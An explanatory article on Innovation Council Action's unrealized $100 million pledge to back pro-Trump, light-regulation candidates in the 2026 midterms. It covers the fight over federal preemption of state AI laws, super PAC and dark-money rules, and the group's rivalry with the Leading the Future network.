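# Innovation Council Action and its $100 million pledge for the 2026 US midterms

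## Background: the fight over AI rules and how outside groups spend on elections

Innovation Council Action is a nonprofit that promotes President Donald Trump's AI agenda. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend more than $100 million on that year's US midterm elections, backing candidates who favored light AI regulation and opposing those who wanted stricter rules (Macias, *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, 2026). In June, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records had found no spending by the group. Three days after the November vote, Hashim wrote in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (2026) that the money "never materialized".

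### Who writes the rules for AI

The group supports federal preemption, in which Congress passes a law that overrides state law on the same subject. Congress has never passed a general law on AI, but many states have passed their own AI laws. In July 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and close to 1,000 more were proposed, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. These laws cover very different subjects. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was aimed at "algorithmic discrimination", where software that helps make decisions about people treats some groups worse than others. New York's RAISE Act puts safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Fortune (2026) dates the AI companies' serious entry into election campaigns to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener.

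The companies have two complaints, which they tend to combine. A firm that sells the same model everywhere has to follow different rules in each state, and a single large state could overregulate the whole industry. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, an account of the industry's advertising plans, includes both complaints. Any uniform national standard, even a severe one, would resolve the first, but only a light one would resolve the second. So "one national rulebook" can mean different things depending on who is asking for it, and much of the later argument in Congress was about what the rulebook would contain.

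### The ten-year ban

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version the House passed on May 22, 2025 would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the law firm Proskauer. It would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, supported the idea, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (2025).

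Senators then rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive federal broadband funds from a program known as BEAD. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said this held $42 billion hostage. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. So did think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

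Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas, worked out a compromise at the end of June. It would have halved the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Blackburn backed out, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed the bill without the ban on July 4.

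That margin probably overstates how much senators disliked preemption itself. Cruz had been bargaining to save a version of the ban only days before, yet he must have voted to remove it, since Tillis was the only senator who didn't. The vote does show that the ban could not pass the Senate once the compromise collapsed. Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and an attempt to attach it to the annual defense bill also failed.

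### Trump's order and the White House framework

With Congress stuck, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law by itself, so Trump targeted the state laws indirectly. The Federal Register published the full text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also put federal funding at risk. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the part of the grants that does not go into building networks. Trump also told agencies to consider whether they could put similar conditions on other grants.

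The order's remaining measures relied on two regulators. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when that power overrides state AI laws. The administration argues that if a state forbids AI systems from producing results that differ across protected groups, developers might have to make their models give false answers to comply. That would deceive customers, which federal law prohibits, so on this reasoning the state law has to give way. The order names Colorado's law as the example.

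Trump also asked two advisers to draft a law, one of them David Sacks, then the special adviser for AI and crypto. He ruled out preempting state laws on child safety or states' own use of AI, as well as most state rules on data centers. Critics disputed his power to override other state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

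The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. Most of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns other subjects, among them children's safety, electricity bills near data centers, copyright and job training. The seventh and last section is about the states. There the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and proposed three limits on state power:

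- States could not regulate the development of AI at all, on the ground that it is interstate by nature and bears on foreign policy and national security.
- They could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be legal without it.
- They could not penalize a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law.

States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control over their own AI purchases. The White House also opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. State rules on developing powerful models would therefore end, and little would replace them. That would appeal to a company worried about strict rules, but it is less clear that a company worried only about the number of rules would need it.

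Innovation Council Action announced itself nine days later. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, told Fox News about Trump, "He built the framework", presumably referring to this document.

### Where preemption stood at the end of 2026

No federal statute overriding state AI laws had passed by late November 2026, but some of the administration's pressure may have worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over Colorado's AI Act, and the state rewrote the law before any judge ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The new law relies on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to tell from the sequence of events alone how much the lawsuits influenced the rewrite.

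The FTC moved more slowly. Trump's deadline for its policy statement was in March, but the commissioners did not vote to seek comment on a draft until July 1, and the statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Proposals in Congress became steadily milder. In early June, a draft surfaced from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about risks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents, and it would bar states from adding new duties for developers in those areas. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI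 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*, counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had come to a vote of the full House.

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published a revision that calls for "floor preemption", which overrides state laws weaker than the federal rule but keeps stronger ones. An ordinary preemption clause also bars states from going beyond the federal rule. By early December there were three serious bills on the most advanced AI, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) pointed out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of them would override stronger state laws, which they called "a remarkable shift". In eighteen months the leading proposal had changed from overriding state AI laws for a decade to preserving the strongest of them.

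### What the midterms decided

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Republicans controlled both chambers before the vote of November 3, 2026, but their House majority was narrow. The House had passed the bill with the ten-year ban by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, 2025), so one member switching sides would have sunk it. That count is only a rough gauge of the majority, because it also reflects absences and defections. When control is that close, a handful of races can decide which bills reach the floor, and a group with $100 million to spend could reasonably hope to influence several of them.

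*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take over in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto for two more years, so Congress will need his agreement to pass any law on preemption in that time, unless it has the two-thirds majorities to override a veto.

### PACs, super PACs and nonprofits

A political action committee (PAC) is an organization that raises money to influence elections and registers with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes reports of federal campaign money. An ordinary PAC can give money directly to candidates, but the law caps how much each donor may give the PAC and how much the PAC may give each candidate.

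A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people, companies and other groups and spend them on elections. It must name its donors, and it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It mostly pays for independent expenditures, which are ads and other messages that openly urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign. These often appear in FEC reports within a day or two. Companies have been free to fund this kind of spending since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010. They have put in $1.58 billion since then, nearly a third of it in the 2026 cycle, according to an unfinished count in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*.

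Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) can work on elections as long as that is not the majority of what it does, and it does not have to disclose its donors. Election spending by such groups is often called dark money because the public can see the spending but not its original source. Budowich has said he does not plan to name contributors (Birnbaum, 2026, *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*).

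A nonprofit and a super PAC can also work together. Suppose a wealthy investor gives $10 million to a nonprofit called Americans for Progress. The nonprofit spends $6 million on staff and on policy ads that don't ask for anyone's vote. It gives the other $4 million to a super PAC, which spends it on television ads against a senator. The super PAC must report where its money came from, and it truthfully lists $4 million from Americans for Progress. A voter who looks up the filing finds the nonprofit's name but not the investor's.

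But the $4 million does appear in the filings, along with its date and the name of the nonprofit, even though the original donor is hidden. Routine transfers between committees are also disclosed, which makes them easy to follow. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) used filings to report that Public First PAC, part of a network that favors AI safeguards, had sent $740,000 to one allied committee and $300,000 to another. FEC filings also show when a 501(c)(4) gives to a federal super PAC or buys its own ads for or against a federal candidate. Ads that only argue for a policy may not appear there.

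### The Fairshake model

The AI groups took their approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve of money, using it to punish candidates who wanted regulation the industry disliked, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost in California's Senate primary. It also helped to unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democratic senator and crypto skeptic. How much Fairshake contributed to these defeats is debatable, because Porter was running against Adam Schiff, who won the seat, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump carried.

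The method can work, though, as long as other politicians believe the money was decisive. A member of Congress who has watched a colleague lose after a $10 million campaign may decide that a vote on crypto rules isn't worth the risk, and the industry then gets what it wants without spending anything in that member's race.

Leading the Future, a pro-industry AI network that started in August 2025 with a $100 million budget, set out to repeat Fairshake's approach. Quiroz-Gutierrez found direct links between the two groups. Andreessen Horowitz, which had been one of Fairshake's largest donors, was now backing the AI network. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake.

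Like these, Innovation Council Action's announcement combined a nine-figure sum with a promise to reward some lawmakers and punish others. Anyone can look up a super PAC's bank balance in its FEC reports and judge how seriously to take the threat, but a new nonprofit publishes no balance. In March 2026, candidates therefore had only the group's word that the $100 million existed.

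## What the group and its backers said they would do

Innovation Council Action went public on Sunday, March 29, 2026, in stories by Axios, the New York Times and Fox News, and Bloomberg followed on Monday. The reporters gave the same round figure but differed on what it covered. Macias wrote for Fox that the group was entering the midterms with plans to spend more than $100 million. The Times reported that the group would spend at least $100 million in 2026 on all its activities, including a large advocacy campaign for the White House's new framework. The difference could be large, because an ad asking viewers to call their senator about state AI laws would count toward the Times's total but wouldn't be election spending.

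Birnbaum reported for Bloomberg that the group incorporated in Utah in 2025. According to Macias, by the launch it had opened a Washington office and had been raising money since late 2025. The Times expected it to start a super PAC as part of the $100 million effort. Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump's AI Agenda* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Axios and Times stories, repeats that expectation.

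Taylor Budowich, the founder and a former White House deputy chief of staff, told Fox that "the cavalry is coming" to help policymakers who stand with Trump and that it would "hold accountable the ones who don't". He also told Bloomberg that he would not name the donors. It is hard to see how he could keep that promise and also put $100 million into races. Anonymous money would have to pass through the nonprofit, which can't devote most of its work to elections. If that limit is measured by spending, a nonprofit with $100 million could put a little under $50 million into elections, including any money it gave to a super PAC. To put $100 million into races, Budowich would have needed either donors willing to be named in public filings or a total budget of more than $200 million. The Times described the plan in broader terms, and that version could work under these rules.

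Other outlets dropped the word "plans" as the story spread. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* described Budowich as already starting a $100 million campaign. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says Budowich "has been handed a boatload of AI cash", but also reports that there is no information about the donors. AI companies and their investors are plausible donors, but the launch coverage contains no evidence that any of them had paid.

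### The scorecard

The group planned to create a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their support for Trump's AI agenda. It would use the ranking to guide its spending, supporting those who scored well and opposing those who scored badly. According to Hoodline's summary of the Times story, the group would send members of Congress questionnaires about the administration's AI priorities. Birnbaum wrote that it would also assess how supportive lawmakers had been so far.

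The questionnaires would probably have mattered more than the voting records, which contained little useful information in March 2026. The Senate's one clear vote on state AI laws had gone 99–1, with only Thom Tillis on the other side, so it couldn't help rank the other 99 senators. The House had voted on its ten-year ban only as part of a large tax bill, so a yes vote might have been about taxes. Challengers who had never served in Congress had no votes there to examine. A questionnaire also gives the group some influence before it spends anything, because a candidate who has promised in writing to support federal preemption, knowing that the group claims to have $100 million, has a reason to keep that promise.

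It is less clear what would have earned a good score. The White House framework has seven sections, and a Republican could agree with those on children and copyright but oppose limits on state law. A Democrat could want a light national standard but vote against Trump on nearly everything else. Budowich spoke about standing with the president, which suggests loyalty would have mattered a good deal, but without the criteria there is no way to know how the group would have graded either of them.

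Reporters also disagreed about how far along the scorecard was. Macias, citing Axios, wrote on March 29 that the group had developed one. Birnbaum wrote the next day that the group was still compiling its ratings, and Axios wrote in mid-April that it "has plans" to use a scorecard. The group appears never to have published scores, criteria or a list of races. In November, after the elections, Hashim reviewed the group's activity and described lobbying, an event and social media videos, but did not mention a scorecard.

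MediaPost reported that lawmakers with an A+ rating "listed in a release" included Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Tillis, along with a Texas Republican it called Nathan Moran. IPWatchdog's *Second C4IP Congressional Scorecard Finds Pro-Innovation Efforts Lacking Among Most DC Lawmakers* (2025) shows that the Council for Innovation Promotion, a separate organization concerned with patents and other intellectual property, had given an A+ to Coons, Tillis and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas a year earlier. The MediaPost report is almost certainly a mistake, most likely because it confused two organizations with similar names. Tillis was a plausible choice for a group that wants to block state AI laws, which may have made the error easier to miss. But the patent group also gave an A to Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the compromise that might have saved the ten-year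 ban on those laws.

### The case for lighter rules, and the replies

The group itself published little of its reasoning. Its website at launch was "barebones", according to Popular Information, and featured materials produced by the Trump White House. The group's supporters explained the reasoning more fully, above all David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, who endorsed the group at its launch.

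They put competition with China first. Budowich told Fox, "America will win the AI race against China, period." In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The reasoning is that complying with rules slows American developers while Chinese developers catch up, and that a lead this short leaves little room for delay.

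The China argument is much stronger against some proposals than others, depending on how much delay each would cause. A law that made a company wait six months before releasing a model could use up most of the lead that Sacks described, while a duty to publish a safety plan might take some staff a few weeks and delay nothing. The launch coverage used the phrase "stricter AI rules", which covers all of these proposals.

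The group also wants a single set of federal rules so that a "patchwork" of state laws doesn't slow American companies down, according to MediaPost. This is a common industry complaint, and even a strict national standard would address it.

The group also argued that the federal rules should be light, on the grounds that companies would produce growth if the government stayed out of their way. On its website, it promised to "unleash American innovation and American prosperity", and it described its purpose as "eliminating red tape". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a similar case for the White House framework in Reason (2026), describing it as a continuation of Trump's approach of putting America ahead by removing barriers.

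By the fall the group was making a different argument. Some AI companies were asking the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and Sacks warned that this was "regulatory capture", in which an industry's established firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Hashim reported that Innovation Council Action repeated the point on social media. The complaint in March had been that rules hold AI companies back, but now it was that they help the biggest ones. Both can be true, because a company with thousands of employees can afford compliance costs that would put a startup out of business. The group, which supported light-touch regulation of AI, was now arguing against requests from some AI companies.

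Supporters of safeguards have their own national security argument, which seems stronger than a general appeal for caution. In May, Kleinman, an AI safeguards advocate, called Anthropic's Mythos the first model to pose significant national security threats and said it would not be the last (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had shared Mythos with the US government and a small number of American technology companies, and the administration was by then running what Fortune described as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for that one model. If officials are already deciding case by case who may use a model, the practical choice is between written rules and improvising each time. Written rules might suit developers better, since they could plan around them. This argument supports rules for the most powerful models, but it does little to defend a state law on hiring software.

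Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacked the premise that AI faces too many barriers. In December 2025 he told NPR that there were "ten times more regulations" for opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill than for AI (Michigan Public, 2025). He was exaggerating, and states had nearly 100 AI laws in force by then. But his question was who was reducing the risks, which the China argument doesn't address. Advocacy organizations raised the same problem from the left in April, when they urged Democrats to refuse support from Leading the Future, the larger pro-industry network. They cited rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies, according to Axios. Faster growth could compensate for some of these harms, but the people harmed may not be the ones who gain.

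### The deleted web pages

Popular Information found that the group had been more dismissive of such worries than its public statements suggest. It reported that the group created web pages, later taken offline, that called concerns about job losses, the energy use of data centers and AI safety "hoaxes".

The newsletter found the group's pages through Bing, which had indexed them before they disappeared. Search engines use programs that visit web pages and record their contents. These programs can find pages that a site's own menu doesn't link to, and the record can remain after a page is gone.

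This is good evidence that the text was on the group's website, but weaker evidence of what the group believed. The pages may have been drafts that Budowich never approved, or a contractor may have written them. Popular Information quoted only the word "hoaxes", so it is unclear whether the pages denied these problems altogether or attacked particular exaggerated claims about them.

The word would have been awkward for the group because the White House framework it set out to promote includes recommendations on electricity bills near data centers, job training and children's safety. The pages therefore dismissed concerns that Trump's own staff had asked Congress to address. They would also have been risky with voters. On the Monday after the launch, Birnbaum noted a new Quinnipiac poll in which more than half of Americans thought AI would probably do more harm than good. Either problem could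 explain why the pages were removed, but the group's reason is unknown.

### Pledged, raised and spent

The pledge was large for this field. AI companies and their executives had already committed nearly $200 million to the 2026 elections, by Popular Information's count, so another $100 million would have increased the total by about half. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that these groups imitated, put $200 million into the 2024 elections, when the presidency was also at stake, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Public Citizen's unfinished tally of reported corporate spending on the 2026 midterms was $517 million, including $294 million from cryptocurrency, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies.

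These figures mix money promised, money received and money spent. Leading the Future had plenty of all three, but reports of how much it raised differ widely. Axios reported that by October 2025 the group had announced raising the full $100 million of its launch budget. But The Texas Tribune (2026) put the amount it raised from August through December at a little more than $50 million. That fits the four gifts of $12.5 million each that Popular Information lists, from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna.

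The network's own figure for the end of 2025 was $125 million. Part of the difference may have been in affiliates such as Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, and part may have been unpaid pledges. Through the end of June 2026, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries, about a quarter of the sum it launched with. Its main super PAC still had $31.5 million after transferring $20 million to two affiliates in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

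Low spending in the spring therefore would not have shown that Innovation Council Action's pledge was empty. By mid-June, the five other AI super PACs had together spent a little over $44 million, according to Transformer, less than half of the $100 million Budowich's group said it would spend alone.

Outsiders could verify less about Innovation Council Action than about comparable groups. Meta had already put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, $20 million for California and $45 million for other states. Public First Action, the main nonprofit on the safeguards side, is a closer comparison because it is also a 501(c)(4). One of its leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, said in April that it had more than $50 million in cash, a figure outsiders could not check. But Anthropic had announced giving it $20 million, and the super PACs tied to it were reporting contributions and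 buying ads. No donor appears to have said publicly that they gave to Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) showed that Innovation Council PAC, the committee that shared the group's website, had raised and spent nothing by April 30.

The March announcement is solid evidence that Budowich wanted lawmakers to expect $100 million in spending, that he said what the money was for, and that Sacks was willing to endorse the effort by name. It can't establish that any donor had promised the money, let alone paid it. Budowich had reason to choose a big number because it might worry lawmakers and attract donors, and a group that only "plans" to spend a sum breaks no rule if it spends less. But he had led MAGA Inc., the main super PAC behind Trump's 2024 campaign, so he knew people who could donate very large sums.

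The group never publicly lowered its $100 million pledge. When Transformer asked in June about the apparent demise of Innovation Council PAC, a spokesperson said the reporting on the group's "spending and structure remains accurate" and had never been tied to that committee. The March stories had reported only plans, so that answer could have been true even if the group had spent nothing on elections.

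## Why Trump's allies wanted their own group and chose Taylor Budowich

AI companies that wanted federal preemption already had a political network, Leading the Future, which launched seven months before Innovation Council Action. It had much the same policy goals and a budget of the same size, and its largest donors had also given millions to Trump's political groups. Reporters generally attribute the second group to the White House's dislike of the first. Their accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, and such sources often want to influence the events they describe. Budowich's career is easier to check because he spent most of it in prominent jobs for Trump.

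### A network for both parties

Leading the Future launched in late August 2025. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a reprint of the press release, describes the network as the AI industry's first comprehensive, bipartisan effort to elect candidates who share its views. The network's supporters included Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

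Leading the Future's founders planned federal and state super PACs to buy ads for and against candidates, and several 501(c)(4) nonprofits to develop policy, organize supporters and score legislators. Innovation Council Action later made similar plans. The clearest difference was that its scorecard would measure support for Trump, while Leading the Future promised to help friendly politicians in either party.

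The two people running the network came from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, founded the digital consulting firm Targeted Victory, which, according to the press release, has worked for more than half of the current Republican leadership in Congress. He had been a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, who now leads the Senate Democrats, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then the governor of New York.

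The industry had practical reasons to work with Democrats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so an ordinary preemption law would need Democratic support even if every Republican voted for it. Republicans had tried to avoid this by putting the ten-year ban in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the ban failed. Leading the Future also wanted to influence state laws directly. It chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio for its first campaigns, and Democrats controlled the legislatures of all but Ohio.

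The White House had little to dislike in the network's policy positions. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote at the launch that they would mostly align with those of David Sacks. In October, Axios said the network's preference for federal over state regulation mirrors Trump's. The disagreement was about which politicians should benefit from the money.

### What the White House objected to

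NBC News reported on October 24, 2025, that the White House was angry with Leading the Future because the group had launched without consulting the administration and Trump's officials feared it could help Democrats win back seats in Congress. An unnamed White House official said that any group run by "Schumer acolytes" would "not have the blessing of the president or his team". The official also warned that donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and said the White House was monitoring carefully.

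The phrase "Schumer acolytes" does not describe the network very well. Vlasto had worked for Schumer in the mid-2000s, about twenty years earlier, and was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that had helped to unseat a senator from Schumer's caucus. The phrase also leaves out Moffatt, whose firm's clients included the Republican National Committee. The official may simply have used Schumer's name to tell Republican donors that they were funding the wrong people.

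The fear of losing the House makes more sense, because Trump and an AI company could want the same AI law and still disagree about a race. Suppose a Democrat in a closely divided district supports a light national standard for AI. Helping that Democrat win would be a good investment for the company, since it would secure a vote for preemption that is hard to get otherwise. But the same victory could end the Republican majority, and with it the party's control over which bills reach the floor and whom the House investigates.

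The damage Leading the Future could do to Republicans therefore depended on which Democrats it supported. Its early choices looked fairly harmless. Popular Information pointed out that the two Democrats it was backing in Illinois, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, were running in districts that Republicans were unlikely to win, so the money was likely to affect only which Democrat took the seat. But in South Florida the network supported a sitting Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while a Republican former mayor was competing for the nomination to run against him, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). The White House had reason to expect at least some such spending, because the network had said from the start that it would back both parties.

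Popular Information reports a broader grievance: Trump's allies were annoyed that the industry's money was not going exclusively to his agenda. A network could meet the narrower request, not to help Democrats in close races, by staying out of competitive districts, but to meet the broader one it would have to stop being bipartisan.

It was also strange for the official to warn some of Trump's most generous supporters that their other political spending could get them into trouble. In September, a month before the warning, Greg and Anna Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given millions to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2024.

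There is little sign that the threat had consequences. Leading the Future's announced fundraising total kept growing through the end of the year, although donors may have promised some of the later money before the warning. Trump appointed Andreessen to his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology around the time Innovation Council Action launched. One anonymous official's words show that somebody in the White House wanted donors to be nervous, but they are much weaker evidence that Trump himself was angry or would have punished anyone.

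### A $5 million pledge in Florida

In February 2026 Leading the Future said it would spend $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed early, become governor of Florida. Popular Information wrote that this was "reportedly" an attempt to strengthen the network's relationship with the White House.

Some of the money followed on March 4, when Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a new state committee, according to Jax Today (2026). Its chairman was Bill Furst, Sarasota County's property appraiser, and its listed address was a Staples store in Tallahassee. WUSF (2026) reported that the committee had no other source of funds as of April and had spent $2 million on ads for Donalds within about a month of registering.

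The ads never mentioned AI. Insurance Journal noted that they concentrated on Trump's endorsement. A network trying to please the president would likely do this, but so would anyone trying to win a Republican primary, where his endorsement was probably the best thing an ad could mention.

Leading the Future had its own reasons to care who succeeded Ron DeSantis as governor of Florida. DeSantis was one of the few prominent Republicans who wanted stronger AI rules. He had supported an "AI Bill of Rights" that failed in the legislature in 2026, and his successor would decide whether to try again. In private conversations and questionnaires, Donalds had endorsed the kind of light federal standard Leading the Future wanted. But he had also supported DeSantis's approach, arguing that states need to protect children from harm linked to AI.

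That ambiguity also attracted the other side. Public First Action, the nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, began advertising for Donalds in mid-July, and by mid-August each network had spent more than $2 million on him. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, explained the overlap by saying that both sides "agree money gets you in the room". Because a network with opposite aims also supported Donalds, ordinary interest in a likely governor could account for much of Leading the Future's pledge. A wish to repair relations with Trump may have influenced the pledge's size or timing, but the spending alone can't establish that.

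As a peace offering, the pledge also addressed only part of the dispute. Helping Trump's preferred candidate for governor showed loyalty but would do nothing to protect the Republican House majority, and Leading the Future did not promise to stop supporting Democrats. If the network hoped to make a separate pro-Trump group unnecessary, it failed, because Innovation Council Action launched less than two months after the pledge.

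### Whether the quarrel created the group

According to Hoodline's summary of a New York Times report, the group grew out of conversations between Sacks and Budowich in the summer of 2025. The main events happened in this order, except that those conversations may have come before or after Leading the Future's launch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the ban on state AI laws |
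| Summer 2025 | Sacks and Budowich talk about what becomes the new group |
| Late August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| September 24, 2025 | Axios reports that Budowich is leaving the White House |
| October 2025 | Innovation Council PAC registers with the FEC |
| October 24, 2025 | NBC News reports the White House's anger at Leading the Future |
| Late 2025 | Innovation Council Action begins raising money |
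| February 2026 | Leading the Future pledges $5 million for Donalds |
| March 29, 2026 | Innovation Council Action goes public |

The warning that NBC reported in October came too late to have started the project, because Sacks and Budowich had already talked and Budowich had already left his job. Holmes (2025), in *Trump staffer leaving White House in highest-profile exit yet of second term*, cited a source who said in September that Budowich was leaving for a new job. The source did not name the job, but it could have been running a new AI group. Innovation Council PAC, which shared the group's website, also registered in October.

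Leading the Future's launch in August is harder to rule out as the trigger. The White House could have been angry for two months before an official complained to NBC. "Summer" could mean June, before the network appeared, or early September, when it was the biggest story in AI politics. Even a conversation in June might have been a response to the network, since Sacks knew many people in the industry and could have heard about it while its founders were still planning it.

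The Senate vote on July 1 is another possible cause. After it, anyone in Trump's circle who wanted to block state AI laws could have concluded that Republicans in Congress needed more pressure. An organization that rewards and punishes lawmakers would be a natural response, and Sacks and Budowich could have thought of it without considering Leading the Future.

Transformer wrote that Innovation Council "was seen as a solution" to the White House's problem with Leading the Future. Popular Information wrote that the group and Budowich's involvement were "designed to placate" the complaints of Trump's allies. Neither article quotes anyone involved in the decision, and Transformer does not identify who saw the group that way. The explanation is plausible, but both articles may well draw the same inference from the same earlier reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

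Budowich gave a different reason in public. He told Fox News that Trump was "leading from the front" on AI and that the organization existed "to make sure he doesn't fight that battle alone". He did not mention the rival network. A fundraiser would have had good reason to avoid the subject, because he might want to ask Leading the Future's donors for money.

The quarrel probably strengthened a plan that was already under way. It gave Budowich a clear pitch to donors, who could now support AI-friendly politics through somebody the White House liked. But this judgment depends on when in the summer Sacks and Budowich first discussed the idea. If it was in September, the case that they were reacting to Leading the Future would be much stronger.

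The similarly named AI Innovation Council (2025) announced its launch on July 23, 2025, about a month before Leading the Future announced its own. James Burnham, a former general counsel of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, founded the council, which also promised to promote Trump's approach to AI. No evidence connects it with Innovation Council Action, so its July launch does not show that Budowich's group existed before Leading the Future.

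### Budowich's career with Trump

The Times's account suggests that Budowich developed the idea for the group with Sacks, and Macias calls him the founder. Popular Information's headline said that the "AI industry" had tapped him, which suggests that companies recruited him to run it, but no reporter has described a search or named another candidate. Since the donors are unknown, there is no way to tell whether AI companies had any part in selecting him.

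Budowich was a senior adviser and chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. in Trump's 2020 campaign. He became Trump's spokesman in 2021, after Trump had left office. Trump was politically weak then, so staying with him probably earned Budowich more trust than joining in 2024 would have.

Budowich then founded and led two organizations that raised money for Trump's return to office, the super PAC MAGA Inc. and the nonprofit Securing American Greatness. He left both in August 2024 to join the official campaign, according to the Axios story that first reported his departure from the White House.

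The news outlet NOTUS credits MAGA Inc. with "raising and spending more than $600 million" during the election cycle. That figure may count the same money twice, once when it was raised and again when it was spent, which would make the operation sound about twice as large as it was. Budowich ran the group but left before the final months of the campaign, when political groups do much of their spending, so he was not responsible for all of the hundreds of millions of dollars it handled.

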